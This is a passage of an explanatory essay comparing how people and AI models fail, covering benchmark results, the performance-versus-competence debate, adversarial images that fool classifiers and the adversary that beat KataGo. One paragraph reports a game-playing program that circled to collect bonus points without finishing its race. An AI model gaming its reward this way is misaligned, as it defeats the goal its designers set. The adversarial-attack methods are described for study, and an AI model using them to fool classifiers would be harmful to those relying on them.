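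McCoy and colleagues concluded that researchers should not evaluate language models as if they were humans, because tests designed for humans can miss weaknesses that only models have. They suggested finding those weaknesses by asking what the system learned to do and looking for tasks that conflict with it.

In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step before answering. They found that the gap between its scores on common and rare tasks almost disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% when it used the second letter.

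The probability of the answer still mattered. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was noticeably better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. The easier test didn't show this gap because o1 scored close to 100% on both orders.

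### Larger models and easy questions

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest from 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical text editing. The researchers estimated how hard people would find each question from features such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They chose the features that best matched what people in a survey expected to be difficult.

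Questions that were harder for people were also clearly harder for models, except for the BLOOM models on addition. This supports Romero and colleagues' objection that human and AI errors correlate once researchers measure difficulty well. But the models also made mistakes on the easiest questions, where no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. It showed no clear improvement on easy ones, although it was almost perfect on the easier science questions.

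Newer models gave more correct answers than older ones, but the title calls them "less reliable" because they tended to give a plausible wrong answer where older models had often produced something that wasn't an answer at all. In a second survey, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only tasks on which both the models and the checkers rarely made mistakes.

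The study did not include models trained to reason. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples in which newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still had problems such as failing easy questions. They picked the examples by hand, so the collection does not show how often these problems occurred.

### Humanity's First Exam

The best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. Its questions are easy to explain, and most people can answer them without special knowledge. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

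The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family contains an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants that require the same skill but change details such as names, clause order or picture layout. The prompts include pictures in 79 families and are text only in the other 57. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models without tools and collected six answers to each prompt.

The usual score, *pass@1*, is the chance that a single answer is right. If a model gets *c* of its six answers to a prompt right, its pass@1 on that prompt is *c*/6.

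A stricter score, *family pass^4*, is the chance that 16 answers are all right, four to each prompt in a family. For each prompt, the researchers first calculate the chance that four answers picked at random from the six would all be right:

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *c*. The result is 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 otherwise. The family's score is the product of the results for its four prompts, so one wrong answer among its 24 cuts a perfect score of 1 to 1/3.

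GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with a pass@1 of 97.8% and a family pass^4 of 92.4%. If each answer independently had a 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would get all 16 answers in a family right about 70% of the time (0.978^16). Its actual score is much higher because its failures are concentrated in a few prompts, so most families have none.

The table compares this calculation with the measured scores for five of the models. The middle column shows the measured chance of getting the same prompt right four times, raised to the fourth power. This assumes only that the four prompts in a family are independent.

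| Model | One answer right | All 16 right, if all answers were independent | All 16 right, if only the prompts were independent | All 16 right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 14% | 25.6% |

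For the four stronger models, the middle column is within four points of the measured score, so the wrong answers cluster mostly on single prompts rather than on whole families. GPT-6.2 Astra gave about 73 wrong answers out of 3,264, and its published scores imply that about a dozen prompts produced nearly all of them.

Asking GPT-6.2 Astra a prompt four times instead of once raises the chance of at least one right answer only from 97.8% to 97.9%. For the much weaker GPT-6 Luna, the chance rises from 74.8% to 85.4%. Astra, the strongest model, therefore fails mostly by repeatedly getting one version of a task wrong while getting similar versions right. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model never got right, and the rest from prompts that it got right only some of the time.

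Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because the best ones gave at least one right answer in every family. But one right answer in 16, to any of four different prompts, is an easy standard to meet. A model's success with one photograph doesn't help someone who needs the keys counted in another. As with potemkin understanding, success on one question is weak evidence that a model will succeed on similar ones.

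Different models also tended to fail on the same prompts. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three prompts in that family led to only 11 wrong answers in total.

### Seeing and reasoning

Kelly and colleagues checked that people could do the tasks by giving each candidate seed prompt to four people, who worked with only pen and paper or a blank notepad. People did best on vision prompts (84% correct) and worst on mathematical and symbolic ones (76%). The models did best on mathematical and symbolic prompts, averaging 98%, and worst on vision, averaging 83%.

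The same reversal appeared across 19 narrower categories, where the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. This correlation would be 1 if the categories had the same order of difficulty for people and models, and −1 if the order were exactly reversed. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models.

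About 73% of the models' wrong answers were perception errors. The largest groups were mistakes about a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). An AI model assigned these causes, and a second one chose the same cause 84% of the time, but no person systematically checked the labels. In about 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was off by only one or had only one wrong element.

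In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar question than the one asked. For example, a model might give the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after someone changed the detail the solution depends on. These errors resemble those McCoy and colleagues predicted, though they made up only a small share here.

Extra reasoning helped much more with symbols than with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A model can catch a slip in a sum by working through it step by step, but if it has misread a picture, further steps may build on the mistake. Some models gained nothing overall. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, scored 86.8% at low effort and 85.8% at its highest setting, a difference small enough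 to be due to chance.

The weakness in vision is also shrinking, though unevenly. GPT-6 Astra had a family pass^4 of 73.9% on vision prompts, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%, slightly higher than its 88.9% on reasoning and language. Claude Fable 5.2, another leading model, scored only 62.4% on vision.

### How the choice of prompts affects the result

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They chose the variants in a similar way, with two more models on the panel. They also required that a failure look absurd to a person. Because they selected prompts this way, GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% error rate does not estimate how often it fails at simple tasks in ordinary use. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts, so they did not choose prompts based on those models'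 failures. But the new models may well share weaknesses with earlier ones from the same companies.

The correlation of −0.64 compares human scores on all 315 candidate seeds with model scores on only the 136 that survived checking. But the broad categories fell in the same order of difficulty when the five models used to choose the seeds were scored on all 315, which makes it less likely that the difference in prompts caused the reversal.

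However, the requirement that prompts make models fail could have contributed to this pattern. A writer who wants a strong model to get a sum wrong may have to make the sum long and fiddly, which also makes it harder for people. A picture of overlapping keys may be enough to make a model miscount, but people can still count them. The mathematical prompts would then be unusually hard for people, unlike the pictures. Newer models that had learned to do fiddly sums would produce this pattern. Testing this explanation would require prompts chosen without looking at what models get wrong.

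People got about a fifth of the candidate prompts wrong, and the reviewer attributed 244 of their 248 wrong answers to human error. Asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. Kelly and colleagues removed 64 families because fewer than three people had solved the seed, then another 115 because of problems such as ambiguous wording or a wrong official answer. On the remaining seeds, people were right 90.8% of the time. This figure overstates their accuracy, because the same answers were used to decide which seeds to keep.

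Twelve of the 18 models had a pass@1 above 90.8%, so under the competitor framing they would have won a test made of things that people find easy. That result would not show that the best model gets a dozen of the prompts wrong nearly every time.

The benchmark is weaker evidence that people would do better on those prompts. The human test did not include the variants, so we don't know how many people would have solved the one that 15 models failed. No one answered a whole family four times either, so there is no human figure to compare with 92.4%. The seeds allow a more direct comparison. All four people solved 86 of them, and on 60 of those at least one model gave at least one wrong answer. But this compares 108 model answers with four human answers for each seed, and someone might have failed some of those 60 if more people had been tested.

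### Wrong rules on abstract puzzles

Models can fail on different questions from people and still go wrong in a similar way. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

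The researchers looked at wrong answers from people and from two models that anyone can download, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the latter of which they ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort. To find a rule that might explain each wrong answer, they started with a short program that carries out the correct rule. An AI model suggested changes to a few lines, and the researchers kept a changed program only if it produced the same wrong grid, though larger grids could differ by up to two squares. They found such a program for about half of people's errors and for 51% to 63% of the models'.

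In one puzzle, the correct rule is to paint the rarest shape red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer matches a program that paints the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third.

Both people and models tended to use rules that were too simple. On the puzzles where a person had written the correct program, the programs behind people's errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones. The method itself tends to shorten programs, but only by 5% when the researchers applied it to correct answers. The programs behind the models' errors were also shorter than the comparison with correct answers would predict, by 12% for Qwen3.5-27B and by 29% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. GPT-OSS-120B simplified less when it reasoned more.

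Rules that fit only some of the examples accounted for about a fifth of the human errors that the method could explain. Among the models, the share ranged from 20% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort to 40% for Qwen3.5-27B. The most common mistake, for people and for every model, was to base the rule on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of its rarity.

LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors by the operations in the programs. With all the models' errors pooled, the classifiers had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.69, which means that, given one human error and one model error, they could tell which was which about two times in three. Guessing would be right half the time.

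| Errors compared with people's | Model's accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low and medium effort | 25% and 51% | 0.68 to 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 0.58 to 0.61 |

People averaged about 60% on a first attempt. The classifiers reliably recognised the errors of models that were less accurate than people, but did not reliably do better than chance on the two more accurate configurations. On this evidence, errors became more human-like as models improved, the opposite of what one might expect from the argument against the competitor framing.

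The method favours this kind of similarity, though. It can explain an error only as a small change to the correct program, and it can replace or remove lines but hardly ever make the rule more complex. A strange answer is therefore likely to be in the half of errors that it can't explain. The classifiers also used rough features, mainly counts of operations, so a better classifier might separate the errors more easily. The comparison covered only the 56 puzzles on which people and every model configuration had made at least one error.

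People and models also failed on largely different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34. Between pairs of model configurations it was 0.49 to 0.82, although three of the four configurations used the same model. Error consistency measures this kind of difference. The classifiers could not detect it because they compared only wrong answers to the same puzzles.

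### Puzzles that are harder for both

Human and model difficulty matched better in a set of Dutch word puzzles. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) gave people and models three clues that all point to one word. For example, the answer to clues about a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession is *advocaat*, which is a surname, a kind of eggnog and the Dutch word for "lawyer". Three people attempted each of the 200 test puzzles and were right 54% of the time on average.

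The table shows how three of the models did on puzzles that none, one, two or all three of the people solved.

| Model | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than the people, but it failed about six times as often on the puzzles that none of them solved as on the puzzles that all of them solved. The pattern was less regular for the smallest models, which solved few puzzles at any level of difficulty.

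One reason for the match is that both people and models did better when the answer was a common word. Words that appear often in Dutch newspapers are familiar to Dutch speakers and are probably also common in a model's training text. Here the influence of text probability makes a model's errors more like a person's.

GPT-5.6 Sol and the best human who attempted every puzzle also made some similar mistakes, giving answers that fitted only one or two of the three clues. These made up 16 of the model's 28 answers first marked wrong in one run, and 31 of the human's 79. The human also left 47 blank, while the model failed to answer seven times because it ran out of room while still reasoning.

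*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about other people's minds, gave a more mixed result. It compared the average accuracy of 22 models on 46 kinds of question with how often two human experts agreed on the answer. For most kinds, the two figures were close. But on some questions about what another person can see, the experts always agreed and the models averaged below 30%. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions, which children learn to solve late, but only 62% on one they learn to solve earlier, about how seeing something leads to knowing it.

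These figures warrant some caution because the models had to answer immediately with an option's letter, and the averages include models from as early as 2023. Agreement between two experts is also only a rough measure of how easy a question is.

### When human difficulty predicts a model's difficulty

When questions require different amounts of the same work, the ones that are harder for people are usually harder for models too. A sum with more carries gives both a person and a model more chances to make a mistake, and a rarer word is harder for both to find. Human difficulty is a poor guide across different kinds of work, such as counting objects in a picture and following a chain of logic, because a model's relative strengths may differ from a person's.

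Both can be true of the same model. In this invented example, the average for each kind of task is close to the one in Humanity's First Exam:

| Task | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Easier picture | 90% | 88% |
| Harder picture | 78% | 78% |
| Easier sum | 82% | 99% |
| Harder sum | 70% | 97% |

Within each kind of task, the problems that are harder for people are also harder for the model. But people do better on pictures than on sums, and the reverse is true of the model. A study of sums alone would therefore find that the same problems are hard for people and models, as Zhou and colleagues did, while a study that compared average scores on the two kinds of task would find the opposite, as Kelly and colleagues did.

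ARC puzzles are an exception to the rule. They all have the same format, but agreement between people and models was weak, perhaps because each puzzle depends on a different idea. The rule also requires large enough differences in human difficulty. In Humanity's First Exam, models did slightly worse on the seeds that all four people solved (89%) than on those that three solved (93%), but one person's mistake is weak evidence that a question is hard.

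An accountant who has seen a model add short columns of figures correctly can therefore expect it to do somewhat worse on long ones. But that doesn't show that the model can read the same figures from a photograph of a receipt, even though she finds reading them easier than adding them. A model is also less likely to fail at an easy task, but it still can. GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 5% of the time on the word puzzles that all three people solved.

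## Whether the failures are alien or the tests unequal

Many of the odd failures described so far happened under conditions that people never face. An image classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list even when none fits, and a language model sometimes has to answer without working anything out first. KataGo lost to an adversary that had practised against a frozen copy of it. Some psychologists and philosophers therefore object to treating such failures as signs of an alien mind. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

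1. Researchers test models under conditions that no human faces.
2. People would also fail in strange ways under those conditions.
3. So the strangeness comes from the test and not from the system.

The premises don't quite support the conclusion. People's failures would also have to be about as common as the model's, and of a similar kind. If a blindfolded cook burns the onions and a robot with its camera switched off puts them in the washing machine, their failures are very different even though the conditions are equal.

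### Performance and competence

The objection relies on a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. *Competence* is a system's underlying knowledge or ability, and *performance* is what it does when it uses that ability. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that anyone comparing people with machines should distinguish performance from competence, as psychologists already do when they compare adults with infants or chimpanzees. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at objects that float in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. They seem to know that things need support, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

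A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but no grammar, which is much better evidence that chimpanzees can't learn a human language than their failure to speak.

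Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- **Give the machine human limits**, for example by blurring its pictures as the human eye does.
- **Give people the machine's limits**, for example by making them choose from its list of labels.
- **Adapt the task to each.** Psychologists who study rewards give rats water and children stickers, because paying both in dollars would be equal but pointless.

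One apparent difference between human and machine vision disappeared when the task was adapted to the machine. People can recognise a plane from a small piece of a photograph, but if the piece is made slightly smaller, they suddenly can't. Networks' accuracy fell only gradually, and one team concluded that human vision works fundamentally differently. But that team had chosen the pieces by testing people. When Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) chose pieces by testing a network instead, in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, the network's accuracy dropped sharply too.

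In another comparison, from 2018, researchers trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not reliably better than chance after a million. Firestone could find no human advantage in the test that would explain the gap, and even ducklings can learn similar tasks. Funke and colleagues question whether the failure shows a basic limit of such networks, though Firestone calls their solution inefficient and brute-force.

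### When something else causes the failure

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) apply the distinction to language models. They observe that researchers are quick to doubt that a good score shows real ability, but tend to accept a bad score as proof that the ability is missing. A bad score may instead be due to an auxiliary factor, such as having to answer in a particular format. They call the habit of ignoring this possibility *auxiliary oversight*.

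Unequal instructions are one such factor. In the sentence "The dogs that the boy feeds bark", the verb "bark" has to agree with "dogs", not the nearer word "boy". A 2022 study found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as people, even on sentences more complicated than any the people had seen.

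A model may also lack the computing time to show what it can do. Millière and Rathkopf tested this with an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations before answering. In their example, someone put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to say what it was. It preferred "jars" after a few repetitions but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

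Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Researchers have trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. Such a network can learn a method that works for every sum and still get some sums wrong, because answers it memorised earlier interfere with it. The errors disappear once further training removes the memorised answers.

It isn't always clear whether a factor is auxiliary. One team found that GPT-3 could match or beat people on puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to?" When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reordered the alphabet, people did about as well as before, but GPT models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The first team replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which models do badly without a tool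 such as a Python interpreter.

Millière and Rathkopf treat the counting as an auxiliary factor, but someone could reasonably say that keeping track of a new order is part of what makes an analogy general. Their definitions don't settle this, because they define competence as what a system can do in fair conditions, and fair conditions as those in which no auxiliary factor interferes. We would have to know what belongs to the competence before we could tell which conditions are fair. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns that disagreements about how to define an ability can look like disagreements about evidence.

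Millière and Rathkopf propose looking inside the model for a mechanism that does the task, then checking whether something else is disrupting it. Researchers have done this for small networks that perform clock arithmetic, but it is much harder for a large chatbot. Without such evidence, a defender of the model can explain away any failure by suggesting another obstacle.

### Unfamiliar methods and idealised people

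Millière and Rathkopf's second bias is *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model which does a task differently from people can't really do it. But a model that adds numbers by a method no person uses can still add, if the method works for numbers of any length. Some linguists make a similar assumption when they argue that language models have no real grasp of grammar because they learn statistically, even though the models often judge sentences much as people do.

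This is a good argument about ability, but it doesn't make the model's errors predictable. Two methods that both work on ordinary sums may fail on different unusual ones. If a model uses an unfamiliar method, that is a reason to test it on cases that people find easy, but it isn't a reason to deny that the model can add.

Buckner criticizes what he calls *anthropofabulation*, which is judging animals or machines by human standards while exaggerating how well humans meet them. For example, some researchers compared children who sat in a parent's lap with chimpanzees tested by strangers behind Plexiglas. Critics of AI similarly overlook how much a child sees when they say that a network needs thousands of pictures to learn what the child learns from one toy. People see roughly ten to twelve separate images per second, so ten minutes with a toy provides 6,000 to 7,200 views, and the child's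 brain may replay them during sleep.

He also compares an AI program with human players of video games. The program was supposed to win a boat race, but it learned to circle endlessly and collect bonus points without finishing. People found this absurd, yet human players of *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a few points. Nobody concludes that these players have misunderstood the game. But they may understand it better than the boat program understood racing. As this objection implies, similar behaviour is no better evidence of similar understanding than different behaviour is of different understanding.

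Buckner is right that people are worse at many things than evaluators assume. Even on the easy questions proposed for Humanity's First Exam, people made plenty of mistakes. That is a good reason to measure human performance instead of assuming it, but it doesn't show that people and models miss the same questions.

### What researchers learned from a horse and some babies

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 talk at the AI conference NeurIPS, Mitchell recommends borrowing methods from research on animals and infants. Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a German horse who answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. In 1904 an official inquiry decided his abilities were genuine, partly because he could answer when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever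 the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight, because the horse was reading people's faces to see when to stop.

Unlike Hans, who performed without the supposed competence, infants may have a competence that they don't show. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and inferred that they think it no longer exists. Many later researchers think young babies know the toy is there but forget to look, or can't coordinate the movements.

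It can take years to find out which explanation is right. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all of them reached for the helper. A second team pointed out in 2012 that the climber had bounced at the top only when it was helped. When the team moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies preferred the other puppet. The original researchers criticized that experiment, and in 2024 a much larger study by 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says such back-and-forth is rare in AI research, where reviewers tend to dismiss repeated experiments as unoriginal.

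Her group's work shows why a score can mislead in both directions. The researchers gave people and several models ConceptARC, a simpler version of the ARC grid puzzles, and asked them to state the rule as well as the answer. When people got the grid right, they gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the other cases, the models had often relied on something incidental, so their scores exaggerated how well they understood the puzzles.

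When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they sometimes stated the right rule but got the grid wrong, for example by misjudging its size. Their scores therefore understated their ability to find the rule. The text version was unequal in another way, because it represented colours as numbers, which the people never saw. One model based its rule on the properties of those numbers. That rule looks bizarre next to a human's, but a person given only the numbers might have tried something similar.

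The competitor framing can therefore hide strengths as well as weaknesses. When the model scores low and the human scores high, readers conclude that the model lacks the ability. They may then avoid using it for related work that it does well, as the parents who saw bizarre answers avoided an otherwise accurate chatbot.

### Pictures altered to fool people

The second premise, that people would also fail strangely, is easiest to test with *adversarial images*, pictures altered to make a classifier choose the wrong label. In a famous example, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, but a network labeled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

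But people may not have been able to see the alterations. Firestone points out that some are too small to change a single pixel on an ordinary screen, and that the eye blurs much of what does appear, whereas the network received the exact numbers. So people may avoid being fooled more because of the limits of monitors and eyes than because of how they recognise pandas.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested networks and people under more similar conditions. They passed pictures through a simulated retina before feeding them to ten networks, then altered each picture until the networks misclassified it, for example labelling a cat as a dog. The alterations were large enough to notice, changing the brightness of pixels by up to 32 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for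 about 63 milliseconds and chose between the two animals. For comparison, they also saw pictures to which the same alteration had been added upside down, which degrades a picture just as much but hardly fools a network.

People chose the wrong animal more often when the alteration was the right way up than when it was upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), by most of the same researchers, puts the increase at between four and nine percentage points in what appears to be the same experiment. Another group of participants, given unlimited time, got 13.5% of the cats and dogs wrong when the alteration was the right way up, compared with 8.9% when it was upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the alteration may simply have covered up useful parts of the picture.

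They therefore tried a different design with much smaller alterations. People saw two copies of a photograph, such as one of an omelette. One copy was altered to make networks classify it as a cat, and the other to make them classify it as a truck. People could look for as long as they liked before saying which copy looked more like a cat. Their answers matched the alterations slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps.

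At that smallest setting, people chose the copy that the networks would choose 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in making the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the size of the effect above chance is

(0.52 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 4% for people

(0.853 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 71% for the network

People responded as if they had followed the alteration on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest, while the network responded as if it had followed it on 71%, about 18 times as often. The effect on people grew as the alterations became stronger, but averaged over four strengths it was still only five to seven percentage points above chance.

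Even these figures overstate the support for the objection, because people had almost nothing but the alteration to base their choice on. When they had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made few mistakes, even with the strongest of the four alterations. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle patterns, but that the patterns affect networks far more.

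### Patterns that look like nothing

Researchers can also fool a classifier with patterns that aren't pictures of anything. A network may label some striped blocks a crossword puzzle with high confidence. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess what a network had called such patterns. Given the network's label and a random one, people picked the network's 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 48 labels to choose from, the network's label was among people's five most popular choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% by chance. The results were similar when the researchers instead asked people what each pattern was.

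Zhou and Firestone compare this to seeing a dog in a cloud. People can say that something looks *like* a dog without thinking that it is one, but a classifier can only choose the label that fits best. If the comparison holds, the network's confidence about the crossword puzzle partly reflects the lack of a "none of these" option.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weaker than it seemed. It varied a lot between people and between images, and people often made educated guesses from simple features such as colour. An orange-yellow blob, for example, matches "bagel" better than it matches most random labels. When the researchers controlled for this, for instance by offering other labels that shared those features, agreement fell almost to chance. They also found it easy to make patterns that fool networks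 but mean nothing to people.

Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this criticism. They also asked people to choose between the network's top two labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for the blob, and people preferred the network's first choice for 71% of the patterns. So colour can't explain all their results. But choosing well between two supplied labels is very different from spontaneously seeing a crossword puzzle in striped blocks.

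Better models may fail in more human ways. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a classifier built to resist small alterations. Some of the alterations that fooled it also changed what people saw, so that people and the classifier both called a house a road and the sea a mountain. In such cases it's hard to say that the model made a mistake. However, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) sums up earlier comparisons as generally finding that people and models diverge systematically, whether or not people's time is limited.

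### The same two labels and no time limit

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, removed several inequalities at once. They took four classifiers trained to resist small alterations. For each pair of classifiers, they used an image generator to make pictures that one classifier confidently called, say, a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels with no time limit. Each of the 1,008 pictures received ten human judgments.

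The pictures were odd, but people mostly agreed about them. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 85% to 87% of the time. Each classifier predicted it only 49% to 51% of the time, no better than chance, on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier.

That last result is less damning than it sounds. On every such picture, one classifier chose each label, so exactly one had to match the person's answer, and the average over the four classifiers had to be 50%. The result is still informative because none of the four did much better than the others. A classifier that saw the pictures as people do would have matched their answers far more than half the time.

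A better test uses classifiers that played no part in making the pictures, so the pictures weren't designed to fool them. Reznik and colleagues tried 17 of these. The classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is moderate, and unequal labels or viewing times can't explain it.

The test was still unequal in one way, because the researchers searched for pictures that made classifiers disagree with one another, but nobody did the same for people. One picture that divides people is the photograph of a dress that spread across the internet in 2015, which some saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. A test made entirely of pictures like that would make human vision look unreliable, and classifiers might agree with one another much more than people did.

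### A Go professional who forgets every game

The objection is more persuasive when applied to KataGo, because the adversary had an advantage that no human player's opponent has ever had. The human equivalent would be a Go professional who forgets each game as soon as it ends, facing an opponent who remembers everything, plays her a million times, and can ask her at any point how she would reply to a particular move. At eight one-hour games a day, this would take about 340 years. For comparison, Buckner estimates that Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 games in his life, while AlphaGo played over 100 million against itself.

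The opponent would probably find a kind of position that the professional reliably misjudges. He could then use it in every game, and she would meet it each time as if for the first time. Someone who saw only the last hundred games might think she had never understood Go.

Suppose the trap works 90% of the time on a professional who hasn't seen it before. Over a hundred games, the professional with no memory of earlier games will lose about 90. An equally good Go player with the same weakness but a normal memory might see through the trap after three losses and never fall for it again. An adversary's high win rate against a frozen program therefore reflects both a weakness and the program's inability to learn from it.

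But the thought experiment doesn't show that the professional's weakness would be anything like KataGo's. KataGo lost in positions that an amateur could have saved. A million games might reveal an equally basic weakness in a professional, or only subtle traps that would catch any human player. No one can run the experiment, so this part of the second premise is a guess. Optical illusions show that people have weaknesses that persist even when they know about them, but nearly everyone sees the same illusions, so a bystander usually couldn't have corrected the mistake.

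Forgetting also doesn't fully explain KataGo's losses. Training it on positions it had lost in effect gave it a memory, but new versions of the attack still beat it.

### Ability and risk

The objection is mainly about whether a system has an ability, rather than how much harm its failures could do. If a model fails only because it had no time to reason, or because its opponent could practise against it indefinitely, the failure is weak evidence about what the model understands or how much its mind resembles ours.

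A model's risk depends on the conditions in which people use it. Suppose a bank replaces the clerks who check cheques with an image classifier. If a forged cheque fools a clerk, she may hear about it and be more careful the next time. The classifier stays the same until the bank updates it. A fraudster who gets hold of a copy can try thousands of forgeries at home and take one that works to the bank. A test that allows endless attempts against a frozen copy would be unfair to a person, but it matches the conditions in which the bank uses the classifier.

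That is why the definition of an unfamiliar failure refers to a competent human *in the same role*. The bank would otherwise employ a clerk with ordinary eyes and an ordinary memory, so it doesn't help the bank that a clerk who forgot every cheque might also have accepted the forgery. Defenders of networks as models of human vision accept this. Buckner says that his argument doesn't make adversarial images less of a security threat, and Zhou and Firestone still call them "dangerous and alarming".

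People aren't immune to mass probing either. A scammer can send the same email to a million people and needs only a few of them to believe it. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that altered pictures could similarly have an effect too weak to notice in one person but reliable across a population. Victims can learn from the experience, but there are always other people who haven't had it yet.

The objection does help in assessing risk when it shows that a test was unlike the model's real work. Zhou and Firestone note that if an attacker changes every pixel by a tiny amount, slightly rotating or resizing the picture usually restores the correct label. Such tiny changes would seldom fool a camera on a moving car, whereas a visible pattern might. Similarly, if the bank gives a language model a calculator and time to reason, the model's arithmetic errors without them matter little to the bank.

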